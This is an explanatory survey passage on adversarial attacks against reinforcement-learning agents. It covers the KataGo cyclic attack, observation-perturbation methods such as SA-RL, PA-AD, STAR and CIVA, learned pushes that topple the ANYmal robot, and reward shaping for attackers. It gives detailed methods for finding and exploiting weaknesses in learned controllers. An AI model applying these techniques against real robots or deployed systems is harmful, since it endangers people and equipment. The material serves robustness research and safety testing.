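The attacks changed during training. After about 220 million training steps, the attacker regularly beat the strongest network when it played without search, by capturing large groups that had almost no empty points left next to them. This attack was nearly useless against a victim that searched with 4,096 visits. The attacker began to win consistently against that much search only towards 500 million steps, using traps that took longer to close. Progress against one victim could also undo progress against another. As an earlier attacker specialised in the strongest network, its win rate against an older network fell to about 22%, even though the older network was weaker.

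### Two ways to beat KataGo

The first attack exploited the way Go games end, which is when both players pass one after the other. Under the computer rules that KataGo had trained on, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. The attacker claimed one corner, scattered stones over the rest of the board and waited for KataGo to pass. It then passed too and won on points. Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, so the win depends on a technicality, but KataGo's pass was still a serious error under the rules in force. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points when it was one move from losing by about 86.

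This attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one Nvidia V100 GPU, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. A crude program that played random moves near the edge of the board won 45% of its games when KataGo played black without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. The attacker lost every game against this version, and the random edge moves also stopped working.

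Training a new attacker against the modified KataGo produced the *cyclic attack*. The attacker first places a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In one game that a Go expert analysed, KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, and the expert thought a player with only a few months' experience might have found the saving move. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that Go programs have difficulty evaluating groups that form a loop, which are rare in normal play.

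These are the results for the strongest cyclic attacker:

| KataGo's search per move | Rule against early passing | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | No | 50 | 72% |

The last figure is uncertain because it rests on 50 games, with a 95% confidence interval from a little under 60% to a little under 85%. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search does help KataGo. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had made the losing move with 1,600. But the attacker had also learned traps that are hard to avoid even with much more search. In five positions from games the attacker won against KataGo at a million visits, KataGo still chose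 a losing move after a billion.

The cyclic attacker took about 2,223 GPU-days to train, 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It needed less than 2% as many games as KataGo's training did, but KataGo's heavy search in the later stages of the curriculum made each game compute-intensive. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, already won 94% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

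The attacker exploited KataGo without becoming a better Go player in general. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ended up with a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 games against the public on an online Go server. In those games, its search still modelled KataGo instead of its human opponents. Wang and colleagues doubted that modelling the humans correctly would have helped much, because the attack transferred poorly even between versions of KataGo.

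### Could people copy the attack?

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the cyclic attack from the game records and then used it without help from a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that someone outside the team was running on the same server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. The attack also worked against another program, Leela Zero, and other people have since used it to beat several top Go programs.

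The trained attacker did far worse against other strong Go programs than against KataGo, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. It still used KataGo's network to predict their moves, so it must often have predicted them wrongly. A human could adapt the general idea to each opponent, so the shared weakness is real, but the trained policy transfers much less well.

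Later versions of KataGo trained on cyclic positions and became hard for the original attacker to beat. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a new attacker that still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network with 65,536 visits.

### Traffic and shared tasks

Unlike Go and sumo, traffic is not zero-sum. In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, Sharif and Marijan (2021) used PPO to train an adversarial car at a simulated T-junction. The victims were fixed driving policies that steered from camera images. The researchers trained the adversarial car against one victim, then tested it on two. It learned to leave the road most of the time while crossing the junction, which gave the other cars' cameras an unusual but physically possible scene. The adversarial car caused driving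 errors, and the researchers later used it to retrain the victims.

It is harder to say what such an error proves. Gleave and colleagues avoided driving because even the best possible driver may be vulnerable to another road user who tries to cause trouble. A collision with a car that swerves at the last moment may therefore reveal nothing that the victim's developers could fix.

The same problem is clearer in cooperative tasks. If two agents share a reward, an attacker can reduce it to zero by doing no work. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) confirms this with an attacker that declined to collect coins. The paper proposes a modified attacker whose behavior must be something that would make sense with some other partner. A fixed victim that scored 240 with its usual partner scored only 4.6 with this attacker. The attack exposed a weakness that a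 developer would want to know about. The victim relied on both agents moving clockwise around each other, and the attacker did not follow that convention.

An attacker may not need to take part in the victim's task. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained neutral agents that share the victims' environment but neither help nor fight them, while keeping every other agent fixed. They report that the victims' win rates fell by 87% to 96% on four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, and by 80% and 40% in two simulated driving tasks.

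Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, also attacked a frozen victim in humanoid sumo. They considered a reward for winning alone too inefficient, so they had a language model write the attacker's reward, with additions such as bonuses for unbalancing the victim. They report higher success rates than earlier attacks. Their attacker also observes what the victim observes, which a real opponent often could not do.

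In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots for a game in which each player tries to reach the other's end of a small field, and tested a physical robot against a human. In simulation, their method had the lowest estimated exploitability of the nine they compared. But they based each robot's estimate on the strongest opponent in their tournament and did not train a new attacker against it. Such an estimate can be too low. In You Shall Not Pass, the ordinary blocker beat the runner in 47% of games, while the trained attacker beat it in 86%.

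## How does an attacker learn a sequence of small perturbations?

An attacker that plays as an opponent can move its whole body, but one that disturbs the victim's inputs, commands or limbs must keep each disturbance within a perturbation budget. Its success therefore depends largely on order and timing. In one simulation by Shi and colleagues, an attacker first turned a four-legged robot towards the edge of some stairs and then made it fall. The turn did no damage by itself. On flat ground, where turning would have gained nothing, the attacker skipped the turn.

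### Why the worst disturbance at each step can be a weak attack

With white-box access, an attacker can build a disturbance without any training. It computes the gradient of the victim's network, which shows how a tiny change in each input would change the output. In the *fast gradient sign method*, the attacker chooses a quantity $J$ that it wants to raise, such as the difference between the victim's action and its usual one. It then shifts every input by the full budget $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises $J$:

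$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_s J).$$

More careful versions take several smaller steps. In each case the attacker solves a new problem at every time step, and this kind of $J$ measures only the immediate change in the victim's action. The robot can recover from a large change if it has enough time, but even a small change may matter a great deal just before a stair.

Some step-by-step attacks do account for future steps by using the victim's *critic*, the network that predicts its future return. They choose the disturbance that leads to the action with the lowest predicted return. However, the critic was trained without an attacker. Suppose a robot that loses its balance nearly always recovers if nobody pushes it again. The critic's predicted return will then be almost as high for the off-balance state as for the steady one, so an attacker that relies on the critic has little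 reason to unbalance the robot. In the earlier example, the first push was worthwhile only because the attacker could push again and make the robot fall. An attacker trained on its own long-run return learns values that account for its later disturbances.

Sun and colleagues sort the existing step-by-step attacks into four types and prove that each type can miss the strongest attack in some situations.

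A victim can be vulnerable to a sequence of perturbations even if it doesn't use a neural network. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues built a small grid with a target and several traps, and calculated the victim's best policy exactly. The attacker could report a neighbouring cell in place of the victim's true position. Without an attack, the victim walked to the target. Under the best attack, it repeatedly ran into a trap and never reached the target. The weakness was in the policy, which chose each action as if the reported position were correct.

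### SA-RL, which outputs the disturbance directly

For victims with neural networks, Zhang and colleagues trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, a method later papers call SA-RL. At each time step, the attacker's network takes the true state as input and outputs one number for every number the victim observes. The program clips each output to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, adds the clipped values to the true state and passes the result to the victim. The attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's, and PPO trains the attacker's network.

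The victims were four simulated robots that had learned to run forwards: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a four-legged ant. The strongest earlier attack brought the half-cheetah and the ant almost to a standstill, but they still earned a small positive reward. The SA-RL attacker made them run backwards, so their reward was negative. Making a robot run backwards takes a long series of coordinated errors, which an attack that spoils each action separately is not designed to produce. The published scores are the lowest the victims earned against attackers trained with a range of settings, so a single training run may well produce a weaker attacker.

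### PA-AD, which chooses what the victim should do

The SA-RL attacker has to find a useful value for every number that the victim observes. This is manageable for the hopper, which observes 11 numbers, but much harder for a victim that plays from images. Sun and colleagues address this with PA-AD, short for "policy adversarial actor director". Their starting point is that a false observation can hurt the victim only by changing its action. If the attacker shows $h(s)$ when the true state is $s$, the victim behaves as though it had a different policy,

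$$\pi_h(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid h(s)).$$

Two false images that produce the same action probabilities are therefore equally good attacks. The attacker can first choose how to change the victim's behaviour and then look for an image that does so.

A *director*, trained by reinforcement learning, makes the first decision. Suppose the victim would go left with probability 0.7, stay put with probability 0.2 and go right with probability 0.1. The director might call for a shift of probability from left to right. The *actor*, which is an optimisation routine and does no learning, then uses the gradients of the victim's network to search the permitted images for one that shifts the probabilities as far as possible in that direction:

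$$g(d, s) = \arg\max_{\tilde s \in B(s)} \lVert \pi(\tilde s) - \pi(s) \rVert \quad \text{with } \pi(\tilde s) - \pi(s) \text{ pointing along } d.$$

Here $d$ is the director's choice and $B(s)$ is the set of observations within the budget. If the direction is right, the attacker does best to shift the victim's action probabilities as far in that direction as the budget allows. With the future held fixed, the victim's expected return is an average over its actions, weighted by their probabilities. If a small shift of probability lowers that average, a larger shift in the same direction lowers it further. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one optimal attack always lies at this outer limit, so the director only needs to consider attacks there.

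For a victim that always takes its top-rated action, the director chooses the action the victim should take. For a robot with continuous actions, the director chooses a target action, and the actor brings the victim's output as close to that target as the budget allows.

In an Atari game, the director therefore chooses among the game's few moves instead of producing an image. It still reads the full game state, so only its output gets smaller. However, the actor needs white-box access to the victim, whereas SA-RL only needs to run it. The proof that PA-AD can find the strongest attack also assumes that the actor finds the best image every time, which it can do only approximately with a neural network.

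Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL and PA-AD for the same number of steps on Atari games. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, their first victim normally scored 21. SA-RL reduced this to 20, while PA-AD reduced it to −21. A simple step-by-step attack reduced it to −14, so training an attacker on long-run return does not automatically make it stronger. Against a second Pong victim, PA-AD did only slightly better than the step-by-step attack, reducing the score to −13 compared with −11.

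The first of these tests used a perturbation budget of 0.0002, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Neighbouring levels in an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so such an image could not store the perturbation. The result shows how sensitive the network is, but it is not a practical attack on a camera.

On the four running robots, the two methods attacked the same victims with the same budgets. Robust Sarsa, the strongest of the earlier attacks, works step by step with a specially trained estimate of the victim's return. The scores are average rewards over 50 episodes, so a lower score means a stronger attack:

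| Victim | Numbers observed | No attack | Random noise | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 17 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

PA-AD had its largest advantage on the ant, which observes by far the most numbers, as expected from the argument about search spaces. But the size of the search space cannot explain all the results, since SA-RL was stronger on the half-cheetah and weaker on the hopper, and both observe few numbers.

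The choice of attacker can greatly change the result of a safety test. One walker was trained to resist disturbed observations. SA-RL reduced its reward from 4,487 to 2,908, but PA-AD reduced it to 1,042 within the same budget. A developer who had tested the walker only with SA-RL would have thought it much safer than it was.

### Toppling a four-legged robot

Shi and colleagues trained attackers against the ANYmal robot. As in SA-RL, the attackers output their disturbances directly. The main difference is that they were rewarded for making the robot fail, because an attacker trained on the negative of the robot's own reward never learned to make it fall. In the first experiments, the attacker targeted the simpler of the two controllers. It read the same observations as that controller and set a new push on the robot's trunk at every control step.

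PPO tends to find an on-off attack, which keeps jumping between the largest push in one direction and the largest push in the other. Such an attack stays within the budget and does topple the robot, but it is a poor model of most real faults. When Shi and colleagues recorded the errors in a real robot's estimate of its orientation, these did not flip rapidly between positive and negative. They therefore subtracted a penalty from the attacker's objective:

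$$\lambda \prod_i \lVert W_i \rVert_\infty .$$

Here $W_i$ holds the weights of the $i$-th layer of the attacker's network, $\lVert W_i \rVert_\infty$ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of $W_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For this kind of network, the product of these norms is an upper limit on the *Lipschitz constant*, which bounds how much the output can change for a given change in the input. If three layers have norms of 2, 1.5 and 2, for example, the product is 6, so changing every input by at most 0.01 changes each output by at most 0.06. The robot's posture usually changes gradually, so an attack with a low Lipschitz constant also tends to change gradually. The smoother attacks still made the robot fall.

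Shi and colleagues compared the attacker with four standard push tests, all using the same force limits:

- a constant push with a random direction and strength
- a new random push every two seconds
- a push of maximum strength in a new random direction every two seconds
- a random impact lasting 0.2 seconds

None of these tests made the robot fall in 1,000 trials, while the learned attacker succeeded every time. Based on those trials, the true rate of falls under random pushes is probably below 0.3%. A random test is very unlikely to produce the particular sequence of pushes that topples the robot.

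Training with random pushes did not remove the problem either. Shi and colleagues trained a similar controller under random forces of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. It withstood stronger attacks than a controller trained without random forces, but a learned attacker limited to 100 newtons per axis still made it fall.

Shi and colleagues also invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the simpler controller by hand. Each had five minutes to try, using joysticks to push the robot and overwrite its sideways and turning commands. Only three made it fall, taking between 4.0 and 11.5 seconds. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained another attacker that could not read the robot's joints and could change its output only five times a second. It brought the robot down in 1.38 seconds on average, enough time for about seven changes. Because the volunteers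 had only a few minutes of practice, the test is better evidence of how hard the weakness is to find by hand than of what a skilled person could eventually do.

The second, competition-tested controller was harder to attack. It reads 208 measurements of the height of the surrounding ground, and its network has a memory. Within the small limits set out earlier, no attacker that used only forces, only orientation errors or only commands could make the robot fall. Attackers that combined any two or all three succeeded, even though they had to choose more numbers at every step, which makes the search harder. Shi and colleagues note that a well-developed controller also often fails in the field through a combination of causes.

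The researchers used only commands and orientation errors in the test on a real robot, because they could not reproduce the simulated forces accurately. With errors of up to 3 degrees, the attack toppled the simulated robot and also defeated the real one, which they stopped early to prevent damage. When they scaled the errors down to a maximum of 2 degrees, the attack failed in both settings. This attack therefore stops working somewhere between 2 and 3 degrees, but the controller may be vulnerable to smaller errors, because an attacker trained from the start with a 2-degree limit might find a different sequence that works.

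The method also succeeded in simulation against a conventional controller on another four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. That controller has no trained policy and plans its movements using an explicit model of the robot's physics. Learned attacks can therefore expose weaknesses in other kinds of controller.

Shi and colleagues did not falsify the 208 height measurements. They acknowledged that these are probably vulnerable too, but doubted that their method was the best way to produce so many numbers at every step.

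### Combining gradients with longer-term aims

An attacker has less to learn if the victim's gradient determines part of each perturbation. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues used this approach in a state-aware attack called STAR. They motivate it with the example of a wheeled robot that has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The robot strayed a little but still reached the goal when they spread the perturbation budget evenly over everything it observed. When they concentrated the same budget on what lay in front of it, the robot ran into hazards and never reached the goal.

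STAR trains a network to decide which inputs matter in each state. The gradient then sets the direction of the disturbance:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, M_{\text{soft}}(s)\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_s J), \qquad M_{\text{soft}}(s) = \beta M(s) + (1-\beta)(1 - M(s)).$$

The mask $M(s)$ is 1 for an important input and 0 otherwise. If $\beta = 0.75$, important inputs receive 75% of the permitted disturbance and the rest receive 25%. The attacker learns the mask from the victim's long-run reward and an added term meant to drive the victim into a wider range of states. This planning is more limited than PA-AD's, in which the director can choose any change in the victim's action. STAR learns only how strongly to disturb each input and still takes the direction of the disturbance from the current step.

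In simulations of two four-legged robots, STAR reduced the victim's reward by 33.9% on the Aliengo and 45.4% on the ANYmal, compared with 28.4% and 38.2% for the best gradient attack. Zhang and colleagues compared STAR only with random noise and gradient attacks, so it is unclear from their results whether it is stronger than SA-RL or PA-AD. The Aliengo controller also seems to have been a weak victim. It reportedly fell on 0.464% of control steps even without an attack, which at 100 steps per second would be about one fall every two seconds. This makes the rise to 1.42% under attack less impressive than it sounds.

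Some image-based victims have a memory, which tends to dilute the effect of a disturbance to any single frame. DreamerV3, for example, learns a *world model*, a network that predicts how the agent's surroundings will develop, and acts on an internal summary of past images that it updates with every new frame. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacks frozen DreamerV3 agents using the victim's critic, without reinforcement learning.

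The attack has a preparation stage and an online stage. In preparation, the attacker computes 600 disturbances, each designed to lower the critic's prediction for one frame. Each frame contains $64 \times 64 \times 3 = 12{,}288$ numbers, but the disturbances have a lot in common. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, extracts the 32 patterns that best account for them. In the online stage, the attacker only has to find 32 coefficients per frame, which set how much of each pattern to add. To keep the disturbance from flickering, it mixes 75% of the previous frame's coefficients with 25% of the newly computed ones.

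Lowering the critic's prediction does not necessarily make the victim act badly, since a different part of the network chooses the actions. Both parts work from the same internal summary, however, so an image that misleads one will probably affect the other. Wang and colleagues tested the attack on a walking task, Pong and Crafter, a survival game that rewards the player for unlocking achievements. The scores are again the victim's average rewards:

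| Task | No attack | CIVA | Strongest rival attack | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 952 | 704 | 731 | 787 |
| Pong | 21 | 3 | 7 | 17 |
| Crafter | 10.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 8.1 |

Each average covers only five episodes, so the smaller differences are uncertain. In walking and Crafter, the strongest competing attack added a single fixed pattern to every frame. It came close to CIVA in walking and matched it in Crafter. Wang and colleagues also report the Pong result as a reward drop of 85.7%, but this treats zero as the lowest possible score. Pong scores go down to −21, so the victim lost 18 of a possible 42 points, or about 43%.

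Wang and colleagues also compare against a learned attacker that they label PA-AD, but the network they describe outputs the perturbation to every pixel directly and learns from the negative of the victim's reward. That is essentially the SA-RL design, which Sun and colleagues had already found ineffective on images. The results are therefore weak evidence of how PA-AD's director and actor would perform against a world-model agent.

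Wang and colleagues then changed one part of CIVA at a time on the walking task, where the full method reduced the victim's reward by 26.1%. With 32 random patterns, the reward fell by only 6.9%. Without the smoothing, it fell by slightly more, 26.8%, but the disturbance changed almost three times as much from frame to frame. The weakest version lowered the world model's prediction of the immediate reward instead of the critic's prediction of the long-run return, and the victim's reward fell by only 4.8%.

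## Why is a sparse attack reward hard to learn from, and can a denser one replace it?

The attackers that made simulated robots run backwards had feedback at every step, because the robot earned less whenever it slowed down even slightly. Attackers rewarded only when the victim fails have much less to learn from, because their reward is *sparse*, meaning that it is the same at almost every step and changes only when a rare event occurs. A sparse reward describes the attacker's goal exactly, but it gives no guidance until the victim has failed at least once.

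### When every episode ends the same way

From a batch of $N$ episodes, a policy-gradient method such as PPO estimates how to change the attacker's parameters $\theta$ roughly as follows:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\text{episodes}} \sum_t \hat A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ points towards parameters that make the recorded action more likely, and the advantage $\hat A_t$ sets the size and sign of the step. Suppose the attacker earns 1 if the victim fails and 0 otherwise, and the victim succeeds in every episode. Then every return is 0, the network that predicts returns learns to predict 0, and every advantage is 0. The batch carries no information about which actions were better. In practice the predictions are slightly wrong, and many implementations of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size,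 so the policy may still change, but only at random.

A penalty of 1 for every step without a failure looks denser, but it has the same problem. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a failure after $T$ steps, the attacker's return is

$$-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} 0.99^t = -100 + 100 \times 0.99^T.$$

Apart from the constant −100, the attacker would get the same return from a single payment of 100 at the moment of failure.

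Suppose an untrained attacker, acting at random, makes the victim fail once in 1,000 episodes on average. The chance of seeing no failure in 1,000 episodes is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one, the attacker needs about 3,000 episodes. Even then, one success is weak evidence of which actions work, since most of the actions in that episode may have had nothing to do with the failure.

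Success rates this low arise easily when an attack needs several correct steps in a row. If a robot falls only after ten correct choices between a push to the left and a push to the right, random pushing succeeds once in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ tries. With twenty choices, it succeeds about once in a million. Early progress is also hard to see. With ten choices, an attacker that learns to choose correctly 60% of the time instead of 50% succeeds about six times as often, but still in only 0.6% of tries. At 90% correct choices, it succeeds in 35% of tries, and a further small improvement in its choices raises the success rate about 200 times as much as the same improvement would at 50%. An attacker may therefore seem to learn nothing for a long time and then improve quickly.

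Delay weakens the signal further. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7%, of its full value. For a controller that acts 50 times a second, 500 steps last ten seconds. A discount factor of 0.999 would raise the figure to 61%, but each return would then depend on many more later actions, making it harder to isolate the effect of any single action.

A better victim fails less often, so the attacker is rewarded less often. If further training reduces the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, 1,000 random episodes contain no failure 99% of the time. Even a vulnerable victim may not fail by chance, as in the standard push tests that Shi and colleagues ran. When an attacker fails against a well-trained victim, the victim may be robust, or the attacker may never have found a success to learn from.

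In some games, an attacker receives the reward often from the start. Gleave and colleagues found that even random opponents won 30% to 50% of the time in Kick and Defend, so an attacker there sees hundreds of wins in its first 1,000 episodes. In You Shall Not Pass, it would see fewer than ten on average, even though the reward has the same form.

### What an outsider can measure

An attacker that knows the victim's reward can use it with the sign reversed as a denser substitute, because it usually changes at every step. But an outsider often doesn't know that reward. Zheng and colleagues point out that it may contain complicated terms that the developers added to help the victim learn. Their attacker therefore has only a yes-or-no indicator of the victim's success. If a robot stumbles badly but recovers in time, the indicator is the same as for a perfect run, so the attacker gets no credit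 for nearly making the robot fail.

In a game that isn't zero-sum, the attacker's own game reward can also be a poor guide. If two drivers each earn points for arriving, an attacker rewarded only with its own points has no reason to delay the other car. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, argue that the earlier attack through an opponent depends heavily on the zero-sum assumption. Zheng and colleagues describe the alternative as maximising the attacker's expected return while minimising the victim's. These aims coincide in a zero-sum game, but in other games the second gives the attacker a direct reason to harm the victim. Pursuing it there requires knowledge of the victim's reward.

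### When the opposite of the victim's reward is the wrong goal

A developer does know the victim's reward, but reversing its sign may still produce the wrong attack. Shi and colleagues tested this on the ANYmal robot. Their own reward for the attacker combines a penalty for every step without a failure with three denser terms:

$$r^{\text{aux}} = c_{\text{orient}}\, g_z + c_{\text{shake}}\,(\omega_x^2 + \omega_y^2) + c_{\text{torque}} \sum_j \max\!\left(\frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\lim,j}} - 1,\ 0\right).$$

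The first term depends on the robot's tilt, with $g_z$ rising from −1 when it stands to 1 when it lies on its back. The second pays the attacker for making the trunk rock, where $\omega_x$ and $\omega_y$ are the speeds of rotation about its two horizontal axes. The third pays for every joint $j$ whose torque $\tau_j$ exceeds its limit, so a joint at 120% of its limit contributes 0.2. Adding intermediate terms like these to guide a learner is called *reward shaping*. The researchers then trained attackers with parts of the reward missing, and one with the negative of the robot's own reward:

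| Attacker's reward | Iterations until training converged | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 240 | Yes |
| Negative of the robot's reward | 320 | No |
| Full reward without the penalty for each step without a failure | 280 | No |
| Full reward without the tilt and rocking terms | 650 | Yes |
| Full reward without the torque term | 720 | Yes |

The two attackers that never toppled the robot had learned to do something else, and they finished learning sooner than the two that lacked some of the shaping terms.

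With the reversed reward, the attacker made the robot track its commanded speed badly and use too much torque. Shi and colleagues explain that a fall brings a reward of 0, which is worth less to this attacker than the penalties a badly walking robot keeps collecting. Suppose the robot loses 0.5 points per step and the attacker gains them. With a discount factor of 0.99, the attacker's return is 50 if the robot walks forever, but only about 20 if it falls after 50 steps. The worse the robot walks, the less reason the attacker has to make it fall. A fall would increase the attacker's return only if the robot were still earning a positive reward on average, because the attacker would then lose points for as long as the robot stayed up.

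This result is consistent with the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, which guarantees that some attack gives a fixed victim its lowest possible reward. This robot may get its lowest reward from a long, clumsy walk.

Removing the penalty for each step without a failure probably had a similar effect. Shi and colleagues give the weights they used to produce falls in another experiment: 0.1 for tilt, 0.05 for rocking, 5 for torque and 1 for the penalty. With those weights, the attacker loses 1.1 points per step while the robot is upright, and steady rocking would have to reach about 4.7 radians per second to offset the loss. Without the penalty, the attacker loses only 0.1 points per step, which rocking at about 1.4 radians per second offsets. The attacker can then keep gaining reward by shaking the robot faster than that without letting it fall. The weights in the ablation may have been different,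 so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

The last two rows of the table suggest that shaping made learning about three times as fast. The researchers report one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated runs, so the exact ratio is uncertain. They also never removed all the shaping terms at once in this comparison.

### Which bonuses leave the goal unchanged

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one form of shaping never changes which policies are best. The designer assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and adds to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$ the bonus

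$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The learner gains when it reaches a state of higher potential and pays when it leaves for a lower one. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is 0 whenever an episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The learner cannot influence its starting state, so the shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for any bonus without this form, there is some environment in which the bonus changes which policies are best.

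A seemingly helpful bonus can go wrong. In the earlier example, the robot falls on the second push, and the two pushes work with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5. If the attacker can also leave an off-balance robot alone so that it recovers, the attacker gains nothing by waiting unless shaping is added.

Suppose the attacker gets a plain bonus of 0.5 every time the robot goes off balance. Its expected return from the steady state is about 1.15 if it keeps pushing, and about 1.18 if it lets the robot recover each time and then unbalances it again. The best policy under this reward therefore never makes the robot fall, even though the reward for a fall is twice the bonus.

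A potential of 0.556 for the off-balance state and 0 for the other two also adds a reward of 0.5 when the robot goes off balance. At the next step, it subtracts 0.556 whether the robot falls or recovers, which is equivalent to 0.5 one step earlier at the example's discount factor of 0.9. The attacker no longer gains anything just by unbalancing the robot repeatedly, and a second push is again better than waiting.

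The ideal potential is the attacker's long-run value for each state, here 0.543 for the steady robot and 0.744 for the off-balance one. Without these potentials, an attacker that looks only one step ahead prefers the trip, which has a 5% chance of causing an immediate fall. With them, the push has an expected immediate reward of 0 and the trip about −0.03, so even that attacker would correctly choose the push. A real attacker doesn't know these values before training. The theorem guarantees only that the best policies stay the same, and a poor guess can still slow learning.

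None of the three shaping terms for the ANYmal attacker has the required form. The rocking term pays for every step of rocking and never takes the payment back, and the torque term works the same way. The tilt term charges the attacker for each step on which the robot stands, whereas a potential-based version would pay for each increase in tilt and charge for each recovery. The terms can therefore change which attack scores highest. Shi and colleagues used this deliberately to look for different weaknesses, this time with attackers that disturbed commands and orientation estimates:

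| Failure the attacker learned to cause | Tilt weight | Rocking weight | Torque weight | Penalty per step without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot falls over | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5 | 1 |
| The robot's base hits one of its front legs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A knee motor exceeds its torque limit | 0 | 0 | 20 | 1 |

The attacker in the middle row had no shaping terms and still found a failure, so the sparse reward alone was enough in this case. That failure was a collision, whereas the attacker with all three terms made the robot fall. Chance may explain part of the difference, since Shi and colleagues note that each training run tends to settle on one strategy and that different random starting networks can lead to different strategies.

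Shaping changes the attacker's preferences, but this does little harm to a developer looking for faults. A fall counts as a fault whatever reward led to it, as long as somebody checks for falls separately. Shaping can mislead the developer when the attacker finds nothing, or when someone treats the failure it found as the worst possible one, because a differently shaped reward might have led to a more serious failure.

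### Paying the attacker to change the victim's behaviour

Tilt and torque are specific to robots. A more general idea is to reward the attacker whenever it makes a good victim act differently. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to You Shall Not Pass and a simulated version of Pong in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They reasoned that a well-trained victim usually chooses the best action, so a different action in nearly the same situation is probably worse. Their attacker could see what the victim observed and did, but not the victim's network.

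The researchers trained two extra networks on records of the games. One predicts the victim's next observation from its current observation and both players' actions. The other imitates the victim's policy. With both, the attacker can estimate how the victim would have reacted to a different move. The method adds the following term to PPO's objective at each step:

$$L_{\text{ad}} = \lVert \hat a_\nu - a_\nu \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat o_\nu - o_\nu \rVert_1.$$

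Here $o_\nu$ and $a_\nu$ are what the victim actually observed and did next. The symbols with hats are the predictions of these for the attacker's new move, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences. The term is large when a small change in the victim's observation causes a large change in its action. Unlike a reward for winning, this term guides learning even if the attacker loses every game.

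An opponent's movements matter more to the victim at some moments than at others, so Wu and colleagues vary the weight of this term from step to step. They use the gradients of the imitation network to estimate how important each input is. They then compare the victim's predicted action with the one the network predicts when it receives only the inputs that describe the attacker, scaled by their importance. If the largest difference between the two actions is $I$, the weight is

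$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + I}.$$

A small $I$ means the attacker's movements largely determine what the victim does, and the weight is then close to 1. When $I = 4$, the weight is 0.2.

In You Shall Not Pass, this attacker won about 60% of games, compared with about 50% for plain PPO, and it reached 50% after 11 million training steps instead of 20 million. In Pong, it won 100% instead of 90%. Feedback at every step helped only when the method applied it at the right moments. With a constant weight on the extra term, the attacker won about 50% of games in You Shall Not Pass, no better than plain PPO. When Wu and colleagues based the weights on random importance scores, the rate fell to about 40%.

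The 50% for plain PPO is far below the 86% that Gleave and colleagues reported in the same game. Wu and colleagues averaged over eight random starting conditions and attribute the gap to reinforcement learning's sensitivity to those conditions. Such sensitivity would fit a sparse reward, because an early lucky win can decide whether a run succeeds. But it also means that the choice of runs can change the result by more than the ten points that separate the two methods. Zheng and colleagues consider the improvement marginal given the effort of training a model of the victim.

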